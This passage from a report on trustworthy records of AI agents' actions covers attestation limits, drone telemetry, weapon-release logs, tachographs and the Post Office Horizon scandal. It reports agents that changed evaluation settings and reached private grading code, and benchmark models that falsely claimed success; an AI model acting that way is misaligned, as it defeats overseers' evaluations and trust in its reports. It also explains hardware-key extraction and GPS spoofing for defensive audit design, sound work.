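A nonce also requires two-way contact, which a vehicle under radio jamming may not have. The standard attestation architecture allows timestamps from synchronised clocks instead, or markers that a trusted party issues periodically. With either one, the verifier knows less precisely when the chip made the quote.

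### What an attested record leaves open

A valid quote shows which software the machine loaded, but that software can still contain mistakes or record a forged response from a service. Sokolov acknowledges that such packages don't by themselves prove that a record is true. They also can't show whether a physical act took place.

The registers can also miss an attack that begins after start-up. An intruder who exploits a bug in a running program may change its behaviour without loading anything that the computer would measure, so the quote would still match the approved values.

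To attest to a particular model, the operator must also include the model file in the measurements. Even then, an outsider who reruns the model may get a different answer, because many models' output is partly random. The quote links an outcome to a machine in a known state, but it doesn't show that the model would produce that outcome again.

The recorder must also be out of the agent's reach while the system runs. According to OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that they were not supposed to reach. Operators therefore need to test a recorder's separation in practice as well as specify it.

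### Cheap physical attacks on secure processors

Sokolov assumes that nobody can extract the chip's signing key and excludes physical attacks from the analysis. Both assumptions are doubtful when an adversary has the machine. In autumn 2025, three research groups published physical attacks on the secure processors in servers, which are another kind of attestation hardware. These processors encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it, and they can attest to which program is running.

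In the cheapest attack, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used about $50 of equipment to defeat Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP protections on servers with an older type of memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then published WireTap, which extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine for less than $1,000.

TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, extended the threat to newer servers, again for less than $1,000. The researchers obtained Intel keys that let them forge attestations for SGX and Intel's newer TDX system, and they extracted secret keys from a program protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. With forged Intel attestations, they could make an AI workload appear to be running under Nvidia's protection for graphics processors when it was not.

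Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise that these products protect against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security around the machines can reduce the risk.

That answer is reasonable for a customer who rents servers in a guarded data centre and trusts the company that runs it. It is much less so when the operator is auditing itself, because the operator decides who can touch the machine. Someone with an extracted attestation key can claim to be running approved software while running something else. An outside verifier would accept the claim until it learned of the extraction and stopped trusting the key.

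Sandia's engineers assumed from the beginning that the host country could reach the sensor, so they designed the enclosure to destroy the sensor's key if anyone tampered with it. Ordinary servers have no such enclosure. A military recorder would need one, but its designers should still plan for the enclosure to fail, since a state that has captured a vehicle can spend far more than $1,000 on opening the recorder.

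The safest evidence from a captured vehicle is therefore whatever it sent out before capture, including any checkpoints that headquarters or an ally holds. Pierson and Robertson's point about public information applies to these checkpoints, which don't have to be secret to be useful. For anything the vehicle recorded after its last contact, headquarters would have to rely on the enclosure.

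## Physical actions: drones, weapon release and the digital tachograph

A sealed enclosure can protect a recorder's key, but the recorder still signs whatever its instruments send it. The computer that deletes a file for an agent can also check that the file is gone, but when an agent moves a vehicle, an instrument has to measure the result before any software can record it. If something makes that instrument give a false reading, the record will be wrong even though its signature is valid.

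### Six records of one drone flight

Suppose an agent at a headquarters receives an instruction to move a surveillance drone to a new area nine kilometres away. The agent calls a tool, gets a reply and reports that the drone has moved. Up to six records could support the report:

| Record | What it shows, if genuine | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's receipt for the request | The agent asked for a move to these coordinates | The request never left headquarters |
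| The ground station's log | The station sent the command | The radio link lost it |
| The drone's acknowledgment | The drone received a valid command | The drone never set off, or turned back |
| The autopilot's position estimate | The autopilot calculated that the drone had arrived | The sensors gave it false readings |
| The satellite receiver's raw position | The receiver computed this position from the signals it picked up | An enemy transmitted those signals |
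| The camera's images | The camera recorded this scene | The images are old, or show nothing that identifies the place |

All six records would also match if the agent misread the order and sent the drone to the coordinates of a different valley. A reader would find the mistake only by comparing the coordinates with the original order.

### What the drone's acknowledgment means

MAVLink is an open protocol for communicating with drones, and two widely used open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, support it. Many military aircraft use other protocols, but MAVLink's documentation is public and makes a useful example. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a command works like this:

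1. The ground station sends a message containing the command's number and up to seven values. For a move, these include the latitude, longitude and altitude.
2. The drone checks the command and quickly replies that it has accepted or rejected it, or that the work is in progress.
3. If no reply arrives, the ground station sends the command again, and it gives up after a set number of attempts.

"Accepted" means the command is valid and the drone's software will try to act on it. At 15 metres per second, the drone needs ten minutes to fly nine kilometres, but the acknowledgment may arrive within a second. An agent that treats the acknowledgment as proof of completion will report the move ten minutes early. If a low battery then forces the drone to turn back, the agent will have reported a move that was never completed.

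A missing acknowledgment is ambiguous too, because the radio link may have lost the command or only the reply. In the second case, the drone is already on its way while the ground station's log shows a failed command.

MAVLink has a fuller procedure for commands that take a long time, though most commands don't use it. The drone can report its progress as a percentage, and it sends a final acknowledgment when the work succeeds, fails or stops early. The final acknowledgment of a successful long command also carries the code for "accepted", so anyone reading the log needs to know which kind of command it was to tell whether the code means "will try" or "done".

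Developers can easily confuse the two meanings. In PX4's *VehicleCommandAck (UORB message)*, the comment beside this code reads "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED", even though the file follows MAVLink's definitions. A developer who relied on the comment might write a tool that returns "move executed" as soon as the drone accepts the command. The agent's false report would then match a valid receipt.

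A better tool would keep reading the drone's position after the acknowledgment. It could return "arrived" only once the drone had stayed within 100 metres of the target for 30 seconds, for example, and the receipt could include those readings.

### What message signing protects

Version 2 of MAVLink lets the drone and the ground station sign their messages. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, this adds 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the radio link, six for the timestamp and six for the signature.

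Like an HMAC, the signature depends on a secret key that both ends share. It is the first 48 bits of a SHA-256 hash of the key, the message and the time. A forger who guesses a message's signature has about one chance in 281 trillion of being right.

Each message's timestamp prevents an attacker from replaying an old command. The receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

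MAVLink's message signing protects a live radio link well, but it provides little evidence afterwards. The ground station has the key, so it could have forged any message attributed to the drone. Developers are also instructed to remove the signatures before they save messages in a telemetry log, because an attacker could otherwise collect many signatures and use them to attack the key. An operator who wants a signed record of the flight therefore has to sign the log separately.

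The protection also depends on how the operator sets up the drone. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists several weaknesses:

- Signing is off by default. If an operator turns it on without loading a key, PX4 still accepts every message.
- The key is in a file on the drone's memory card, and anyone who has the card can read it. An enemy who recovers one drone could forge commands to any other drone that uses the same key.
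- PX4 saves the latest message time only during an orderly shutdown, but most people switch off a drone by pulling out the battery. After a restart, the drone may therefore accept old messages until it gets the correct time.
- PX4 always accepts three kinds of message unsigned: radio status, nearby air traffic and collision warnings. Someone could use these to put a nonexistent aircraft into the drone's records.

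### When the satellite position is false

MAVLink has separate messages for the raw position from the satellite receiver and for the autopilot's position estimate, which combines satellite data with readings from sensors such as accelerometers. An operator should keep both, because a disagreement between them can reveal a fault.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. In spoofing, an attacker transmits stronger imitations of these signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. Signing the receiver's output doesn't help, because the position is already false when it is signed.

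Other sensors can expose a sudden change. If the satellite position jumps five kilometres in one second while the accelerometers show steady flight, the autopilot can reject the new position. An attacker might instead shift the position by one metre every second. After ten minutes, the drone would be 600 metres from the place recorded in its log, although no single step looked unusual. The accelerometers may not reveal the drift, because their own small errors also build up over that time.

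Some receivers try to detect spoofing and raise a warning flag. But according to documentation from ROS, an open-source collection of software for robots, the flag in one type of receiver message shows only the detector's current state. A harness that read the flag once, after the drone had arrived, could miss a warning from several minutes earlier, so the operator needs to log the flag throughout the flight.

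Open-source drone software has only recently begun to pass on these warnings. ArduPilot's (2025) notes from a September call describe a new MAVLink message that reports satellite errors and spoofing to the ground station. The developers discussed whether drones should send it by default. On PX4's forum, a user started the thread *GPS jamming and spoofing* after finding two new settings for such checks but no documentation.

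The camera provides a more independent check, because false satellite signals don't change the view of the ground. Headquarters could wait until the drone reported its arrival, choose a nearby road junction at random and have the camera photograph it. The random choice would make an old recording useless, as a nonce does in an attestation. This wouldn't work through cloud or over open sea, and an enemy who controlled the drone's software might be able to fabricate the image.

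### What a weapon-release record shows

Military aircraft carry bombs, fuel tanks and other "stores" on racks. When the pilot gives the command to drop a bomb, the aircraft sends an electrical signal to the rack, which opens its supports and releases the bomb. Many racks use a small explosive cartridge to do this. A record could cover any of these steps.

A signal from the rack is better evidence that a bomb was released than the release command. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2088B*, a standard for bomb racks, one signal changes only when both the front and rear supports have opened. Even then, the bomb could stick to the rack, so a separate sensor must show whether it is still there. The U.S. Air Force's term "hung ordnance" covers stores, such as bombs, that failed to release.

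Two accidents with 25-pound practice bombs show how these records can differ. On 29 November 2006, the pilot of an A-10 attack aircraft tried to drop a bomb over a range in South Korea. According to Stars and Stripes' *Rack blamed in dummy bomb mishap in South Korea* (2007), the rack malfunctioned and left the bomb hanging loose. The bomb fell off on the way back to base and damaged a wire factory, but nobody was hurt.

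The second accident, in Tulsa, Oklahoma, on 13 March 2008, was harder to notice. Clark (2008) reports in *Air Force Releases Report On Accidental Dummy Bomb Drop In Tulsa* that an F-16 took off with six practice bombs and lost one a few minutes later. The pilot had no indication of the loss, flew on to a range in Kansas and made six passes to drop six bombs. On the last pass, neither the pilot nor the range control officer saw a bomb hit the ground.

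The pilot of the other aircraft then flew close to check the racks and correctly confirmed that all six bombs were gone. One of them had ended up in the bathroom of an apartment in Tulsa. After the aircraft landed, a weapons loader found that one of the cartridges had never fired.

| Evidence | South Korea, 2006 | Tulsa, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Release command | The pilot gave it over the range | The pilot made six release passes over the range |
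| Release mechanism | The rack malfunctioned | One cartridge never fired |
| Bomb on the rack after the last attempt | Yes, hanging loose | No |
| Where the bomb landed | On a factory, during the flight home | On an apartment building, soon after take-off |

In both cases, a log of the pilot's commands would have suggested that every bomb had fallen on the range. A sensor that checked the racks only after landing would have found them empty, which would have seemed to confirm the log. To find out when and where each bomb fell, an investigator would need a continuous record of the aircraft's position and of whether the bomb was still on its rack.

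People fill some of these gaps. Another U.S. Air Force instruction requires aircrews returning with a hung store to report its type, quantity and location, and whether it is live. In Tulsa, people watching for an impact noticed the first sign of trouble, and a person inspecting the cartridges found the decisive physical evidence.

Even a perfect release record shows only that a bomb left the rack at a certain time and place, not whether it exploded, what it hit or whether the crew had identified the target correctly. If an agent reported "target destroyed" because the rack had opened, no record on the aircraft could support that claim.

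### How well agents judge physical results

An agent with a camera could inspect the result itself, as the second pilot did over Kansas. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, VIGIL, puts a model in a simulated house and gives it one first-person image at each step. The model gets no message about whether an action worked. It must end the task with a report, such as "success", "fail" or "open", which a program compares with the true state of the house.

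The researchers ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks, from identifying whether an object was on or off to finding and moving things. They gave each model two main scores. One is the share of tasks in which the house ended in the required state. The other counts only the tasks in which the model also reported that state correctly. They also counted false reports as a share of all tasks:

| Model | Reached the required state | Reached it and reported correctly | Made a false report |
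|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

These models are no longer current, and simulated houses are very different from a battlefield. Chen and colleagues also note that requiring a report may produce some of the errors. Still, the two scores separate failures that an ordinary success rate would combine. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state about as often as Doubao-Seed-1.8 (39.9%), but it both reached that state and reported correctly in only 17.4% of tasks. In about half of the tasks in which it reached the required state, it continued until it ran out of steps and never reported.

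For the ten models that the researchers studied in detail, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no measurable progress. The models may have misjudged what they saw, or they may have used "success" as a default way to end the task. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers then gave the models two extra signals, one for when an object was too far away to reach and one for when something blocked the path. Like a MAVLink acknowledgment, these signals provided information about an action but didn't confirm that the task was complete.

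The effect depended on the model. Gemini's rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13 percentage points, and its false reports fell by 9.2 points. Claude's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and it ran out of steps more often. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in more than half of the tasks. Better feedback from the equipment can therefore improve an agent's reports, but the operator still needs a separate check of the final state.

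### Twenty years of the digital tachograph

Europe's digital tachograph system is the longest-running large trial of signed records of physical actions. EU law generally limits drivers of heavy lorries and coaches to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A tachograph records when the vehicle moves and when the driver rests. Most new lorries over 3.5 tonnes and most new coaches have had to carry a digital one since May 2006.

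The driver and the haulage company may both profit from a false record, and they have the vehicle to themselves for months at a time. The designers therefore faced much the same problem as the engineers of test-ban sensors. The system works in five steps:

1. A motion sensor on the gearbox detects the turning of a metal part and sends electrical pulses to a recording unit in the cab.
2. An approved workshop pairs the sensor with the unit by giving them a shared secret key. It also calibrates the system and seals the connections.
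3. The sensor keeps its own count of the pulses and sends it to the unit in encrypted form. If someone adds or removes pulses on the cable, the two counts will differ.
4. The unit stores the driving and rest times in its own memory and on the driver's personal smart card.
5. When an inspector downloads the data, the unit or the card signs it with a private key. The inspector checks the signature using certificates that lead back to a root key held by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

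This makes it difficult to alter the data in transit or in storage, so cheating often happens earlier. One well-known method is to put a strong magnet near the motion sensor. The sensor stops detecting movement, and the unit records that the lorry is parked and the driver is resting. The encrypted count still matches the pulses, because neither registers any movement, so the unit signs a false record.

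Other methods include modifying the sensor or the recording unit, and driving with a colleague's card. With a borrowed card, the unit records the correct movements under the wrong name.

Regulators responded by adding other sources of evidence. From October 2012, new units had to check the motion sensor's data against an independent source of motion data. The "smart" tachograph, required in newly registered vehicles from June 2019, also uses a satellite receiver to record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving.

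The smart tachograph also compares the speed from the motion sensor with the speed from the satellite receiver. It records a conflict if they differ by more than about 10 kilometres per hour over several minutes, and it discards the largest differences so that a brief satellite error doesn't trigger one. If a magnet blocked the sensor on a lorry travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, the difference would be 80 and the unit would record a conflict. A sensor that read 8 kilometres per hour too low would not trigger a conflict, which could hide some speeding but not the hours of driving.

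A driver could try to defeat this check by jamming or spoofing the satellite signal. A second version of the smart tachograph, required in newly registered vehicles from August 2023, can use a feature of Europe's Galileo satellites that authenticates their messages. Each satellite sends an authentication code and releases the key for it a short time later, much like the delayed keys that Simmons considered for test-ban sensors. A spoofer can't compute the code in time to forge a message, but it may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a short delay, which would shift the calculated position.

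The system still includes human inspection. A workshop must inspect each tachograph at least every two years. Smart tachographs also let roadside inspectors read a few warnings, including motion conflicts and sensor faults, by short-range radio as a lorry passes. Inspectors use these warnings to choose which vehicles to stop, but EU law doesn't allow automatic fines based on them.

EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, which averages six to seven days a year for a driver who works 220. But many of these checks involve reading the tachograph's data, and a successful manipulation produces data that looks normal. The number of manipulations that inspectors find is therefore a lower limit on the number that exist.

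### Choosing a remedy

The tachograph and the drone allow broadly the same remedies, each of which leaves something unseen:

| Remedy | Main costs | What it can expose | What still goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing inside the sensor | A processor and key in each sensor, and new pairing after repairs | Changes to a reading after it leaves the sensor | Magnets, false satellite signals and anything else that misleads the sensor |
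| Authenticated satellite signals | New receivers | Invented satellite messages | Genuine signals that someone has delayed and rebroadcast |
| A second kind of sensor | Weight, power, and staff time to investigate false alarms | A deception that affects only one sensor | Small differences, and deceptions that affect both sensors |
| Human inspection | Staff time and travel, and danger in a war zone | Worn or altered parts, and the physical result | Whatever happens between inspections or out of reach |

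Signing inside the sensor also uses radio capacity, which may be scarce in the field. If a drone sends 50 messages per second, MAVLink's 13 bytes per message add 650 bytes per second. Adding a 64-byte Ed25519 signature to every message, so that outsiders could check it, would take 3,200 bytes per second, nearly half the capacity of a 57,600-bit-per-second radio. The drone could instead link its messages in a hash chain and sign the latest hash once a second, which would take only 64 bytes per second. If an enemy destroyed the drone, usually no more than the last second of messages would be left unsigned.

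For the surveillance drone, a second kind of sensor is probably the best value, because the drone already carries a camera and headquarters already receives its images. The camera and the satellite receiver should sign with separate keys, so that someone who stole one key couldn't forge both records. A second sensor is less useful if it depends on the first. For example, if the drone's software labels each image with the satellite position, the label will repeat any error in that position, so headquarters has to compare the image itself with a map.

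A weapon strike is harder to confirm, because no sensor on the rack can see the target. A drone's camera might, but smoke or darkness could hide the damage for hours. Until someone can examine the target, an accurate report would give the time and place the weapon left the aircraft and list its effect as unknown.

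## When system records are wrong: the Post Office Horizon case

A driver can make a tachograph sign a false record by putting a magnet on its sensor, but software can also write false records when nobody is trying to cheat. This happened with Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the British Post Office. From 1999, Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts that the subpostmasters who ran the branches could not explain. The Post Office held them responsible for the shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of them, and courts generally believed the records.

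A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Peter Fraser (2019) found that the original Horizon was not robust, and that its 2010 online replacement did not justify the Post Office's confidence in its accuracy. Both sides' technical experts agreed that the version in use by 2019 was far more robust.

### How Horizon arrived at a shortfall

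Subpostmasters and their assistants entered each sale, bill payment or deposit at a Horizon terminal, called a counter. Every four or five weeks, the branch had to balance its accounts:

1. At the start of the period, the cash and stock in the branch were supposed to match Horizon's figures.
2. During the period, Horizon recorded every transaction and every delivery of cash or stock.
3. At the end, it calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have.
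4. The subpostmaster counted what was there. If there was less, the branch had a shortfall.

Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 and a customer deposits £500 in cash. The branch should now have £10,500. If a software error counts the deposit twice, Horizon will record a balance of £11,000 and show a shortfall of £500. A theft of £500 from the till would produce the same shortfall.

Horizon also copied transaction data to an audit store, which staff could read but nobody was supposed to be able to change. The Post Office's technical expert, Robert Worden, called the store a secure "gold standard" for branch accounts, and Fraser agreed that it held the best available evidence of what had happened on the system.

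### A lost transaction that left no gap

In the original version of Horizon, each counter stored its data as numbered messages and copied them elsewhere, such as to the branch's other counters, a server in the data centre or a second disk in the same machine. When an engineer replaced a counter, the new one rebuilt its records from these copies, but sometimes it stopped copying too early.

In one incident, the new counter copied messages up to number 660 and then wrote a new message as number 661. But the old counter had already used 661 for a message that the new one hadn't yet copied. The new counter could no longer copy that message because its number was taken.

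A gap in the numbering would normally reveal a missing entry, which is the idea behind the numbered channels in *HANSARD*. Here there was no gap, because a new message had taken the lost message's number. Once such a sequence reached the audit store, the store would have preserved the error.

Fujitsu opened an entry for this fault in its database of known errors in December 2000. The entry, last updated in July 2007, refers to 88 incident reports. The sums could be trivial. In November 2001, three overwritten messages left one branch's receipts and payments £3.27 apart. Fujitsu's engineers could recover the lost messages from the second disk, but only if someone realised they were missing.

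Other errors involved more money. A subpostmaster named Latif told the court that he had transferred £2,000 from one terminal to another and the money had disappeared from Horizon. The Post Office's witness said this could not have happened if Latif had followed the correct steps. He had trained other subpostmasters for the Post Office, and Fraser believed him.

Some faults affected only Horizon's reports. In 2000, for example, an £81 deposit appeared in two consecutive daily reports because someone had entered it in the brief interval between two of the system's operations. The underlying accounts were still correct. But if a subpostmaster saw a false shortfall in a report, paid it and closed the period, the payment became a real loss.

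Horizon's protections therefore left a gap on each of the three questions:

| Question | Protection | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the record? | Nobody was supposed to be able to change data in the audit store | Changes before the data reached the store, and changes to reports made from other data |
| Is anything missing? | Each counter numbered its messages | A new message could take a lost one's number |
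| Was it true when written? | The subpostmaster counted the cash and stock | The Post Office usually treated a mismatch as the subpostmaster's fault |

The physical count was a good independent check, and it detected errors. But the Post Office treated the result as evidence against the person who had done the counting.

### How Fujitsu staff could change branch data

Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original Horizon, they could also insert an entry through the branch's counter, so it looked as if the subpostmaster had made it.

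This weakens Worden's claim that the audit store could contain only events that originated at the counter, because a support engineer's entry could also count as originating there. Sealing that entry afterwards would only have preserved the false impression of who had made it.

According to Fraser, Fujitsu tried to keep the extent of these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office. As a result, the Post Office had made misleading public statements about them. The truth emerged from the evidence of Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer.

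Remote access has legitimate uses, including repairing the overwritten messages. But a subpostmaster who denied making an entry had no way to show that someone else could have made it.

### The audit data that the Post Office didn't consult

In many disputes, the Post Office relied on management data from a separate reporting system called Credence instead of the audit store. In 2011, the accountants Ernst & Young found that several Credence users could change reports, including ones that the Post Office might use as evidence, without a documented request or approval. Credence's times also differed from Fujitsu's by an hour.

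A dispute in October 2012 shows why the choice of record mattered. A customer at the branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire, paid a £76.09 telephone bill, and according to Credence, the subpostmaster then reversed the payment. The Post Office demanded the money from him. He paid but denied making the reversal, and he hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer later read the audit data, which showed that the subpostmaster had not made the reversal.

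Fraser pointed out that if the subpostmaster had simply paid, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to, and the unreliability of the management data would not have come to light in this way.

Fujitsu charged for audit data above a yearly allowance, apparently hundreds of pounds per request, and some Post Office documents suggest that this discouraged staff from requesting it. Fraser did not accept cost as an excuse in a serious dispute. An earlier High Court judgment in the same litigation, *Post Office Group Litigation*, covers the case of a subpostmaster named Stubbs, whose MP had been promised a full investigation. On the evidence before the court, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

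### The convictions

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters on evidence that was false because of faults in Horizon. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported total at more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases.

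Seema Misra, who ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, was one of those convicted. She was eight weeks pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010, and the Court of Appeal did not overturn her conviction until April 2021. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon. It also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, even though the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

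The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024, quashed most of the remaining convictions at once. It did not cover about 100 prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had brought with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported complaints that the department was delaying its review of those cases.

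### The presumption that a computer was working

The records became harder to challenge in English courts in 2000, when section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 stopped applying. It had required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in court to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly, apart from any fault that could not have affected the document.

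In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule without replacing it. Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant produces evidence that the computer may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was.

According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for this change when the Law Commission consulted on it. The first Horizon prosecutions began the year it took effect, so the Post Office did not have to start by proving its new system was reliable.

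A defendant needs only to raise a doubt to overcome the presumption. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues, the evidence for that doubt is usually inside the system, where the defendant can't get at it. A subpostmaster could describe an unexplained shortfall, but Fujitsu held the list of known errors.

The main argument for the presumption is practical. Officials have told Parliament that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could cause long delays. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, used the same fact to challenge the presumption. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, she asked how the law can leave computer evidence beyond question if it is so widespread.

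Proving the reliability of every email server and speed camera would waste a great deal of court time. This is an argument for accepting undisputed evidence quickly, but it does little to justify presuming that a disputed record is correct.

### The 2025 call for evidence and its aftermath

Between 21 January and 15 April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It suggested that any reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

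This distinction may be hard to apply. Horizon mostly recorded what people typed, but several of its errors arose when it copied or reported those entries. An agent's execution log would be just as hard to classify, because it records messages between the harness and the tools, but the software also determines which calls count as successful.

PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, asked the ministry to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. They also wanted prosecutors to acknowledge that a system's errors can be important evidence for the defence.

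Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. An amendment debated in February 2026 would have restored a requirement for prosecutors to show that computer evidence was reliable. The version debated on 10 March, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reports, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

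- nobody challenged it
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable

This would have answered much of the practical objection, because courts could have accepted routine evidence unchallenged. James Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

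Kidron raised the harder problem that a right to challenge a record is of little use to someone who can't examine the system behind it. Keeping or abolishing the presumption would not solve this without a duty to disclose.

Shami Chakrabarti, who had proposed the March amendment, withdrew it after the minister, Alison Levitt, favoured dealing with the issue through the Criminal Procedure Rules. The bill has since become law, but the presumption remains almost seven years after Fraser's judgment. The explanatory note to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, lists no change on computer evidence. On its page, updated since the change of government in 2026, the ministry still promises a summary of the responses "in due course".

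### Would an independent record have exposed the errors?

A supporter of signed logs could reply that Horizon's failure was in one company's records, and that records kept by someone else would have exposed it. Much of the evidence supports this. The second disk exposed the overwritten messages, and at Lepton the audit data contradicted the management data. Many transactions also left a record with an outside organisation, such as a bank or an electricity company.

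But outside records could produce false alarms too. Customers could cash vouchers called giros at a post office. The branch entered each payment on Horizon and posted the paper voucher to Girobank, which compared the two. If the post left at 4.30 pm and a customer cashed an £85 giro at 4.45 pm, Horizon recorded the payment that day but the voucher missed the post. Girobank then issued an error notice for the discrepancy, although both records were accurate. The Post Office's lawyers argued that the notice would affect the branch's accounts only if the subpostmaster accepted it.

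The National Lottery caused a larger problem. Its terminals ran on a separate system with no electronic link to Horizon, so branches had to transfer the figures themselves. In 2007 the Post Office issued lottery corrections worth about £22.8 million. By 2011 the figure had fallen to £4.5 million, and in 2012, when the Post Office introduced an automatic data feed, it fell below £1 million. Fraser attributed the fall to the repair of a deficiency in Horizon, not to greater care by subpostmasters.

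Some transactions involved no outside party. When Latif moved £2,000 between two terminals in the same branch, no bank or customer had a record of it. For transfers like this, the only independent evidence was the cash itself and the word of the person who counted it.

The reply is therefore right about many of the errors, but a second record helps only if someone checks it and investigates any mismatch without assuming who is at fault. The Post Office had better evidence than it used, and more records would not have changed its habit of blaming subpostmasters.

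### When someone disputes an agent's log

The Horizon case is a poor reason to trust an agent's report over its log. The subpostmasters were generally truthful and the system was wrong, whereas Yang and colleagues found that agents often make false reports. If an agent reports that a job is done but the log contains no such action, the owner should usually doubt the report first.

The closer parallel to Horizon is a case where an agent's log makes a person appear to be at fault. Suppose a log records that an officer approved a drone's route over a restricted area, and the officer denies it. The approval might be genuine, or the harness might have attached an old approval to a new route. A valid signature on the entry doesn't establish which happened, just as NabaOS could sign a valid receipt for a false tool response.

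Before relying on a disputed entry, an investigator needs to know how often the system makes errors of that kind. A low overall error rate can be misleading, because even a very reliable system can be wrong in a large share of disputes. During the trial, the Post Office's counsel suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a loss because of a Horizon fault, a claim Fraser rejected.

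Suppose 10,000 branches each submit 12 accounts a year, or 120,000 accounts. If software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, there will be 12 false shortfalls. If theft causes 12 real ones, half of the shortfalls investigators see will be false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. An operator could estimate the error rate of an agent's log by performing known actions and checking the entries, as Datadog did with Microsoft's audit log.

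The person accused also needs to know about faults that the system's maker has already found. In February 2006, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that one Horizon problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu did not disclose about 5,000 entries from its database of known errors until September 2019, months after the trial had ended. An employee accused on the basis of Copilot's log would be in a similar position, because Microsoft decided not to tell customers that file names were missing from it.

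Companies may also prefer not to investigate possible errors in their systems. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on an online article about a Horizon error involving £24,000. Later the same day, the executive who had ordered the review told staff to stand down. The reason is unknown because the Post Office redacted much of the email chain.

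Finally, people need a practical way to contest the record. The subpostmaster at Lepton hired a forensic accountant over £76.09, which few people would do. It would be fairer to require whoever relies on a log to supply the original data and the list of known faults at its own expense. The decision would then go to someone who neither wrote the log nor depends on its being right. In an armed force, where much of the data would be secret, this could be a security-cleared examiner from outside both the unit and the supplier.

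The data must also still exist when someone investigates. A subpostmaster reported a discrepancy on 29 June 2000, but the report did not reach the right technical team until 17 July. By then the system had archived the branch's messages. Fujitsu asked the subpostmaster for more information before it would investigate, and the subpostmaster apparently gave up. Nineteen years later, Fraser accepted the incident as evidence that a defect had caused a shortfall of £323.32. An operator should therefore preserve the original records as soon as someone disputes them, before routine deletion or archiving makes them unavailable.

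## Logging mandates and what they cost to meet

An operator can settle a dispute only with records it has kept, and keeping them takes money and staff. The best public evidence of this burden comes from the US government. In August 2021, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered federal agencies to log computer activity in much more detail. Two years later, most of the main civilian agencies had not reached the lowest passing level, and in May 2026 OMB replaced the order with a less demanding one. Neither order sets rules for AI agents' actions, but the work is similar because agencies have to store a large volume of records written by software and find people to read them.

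### What the 2021 memorandum required

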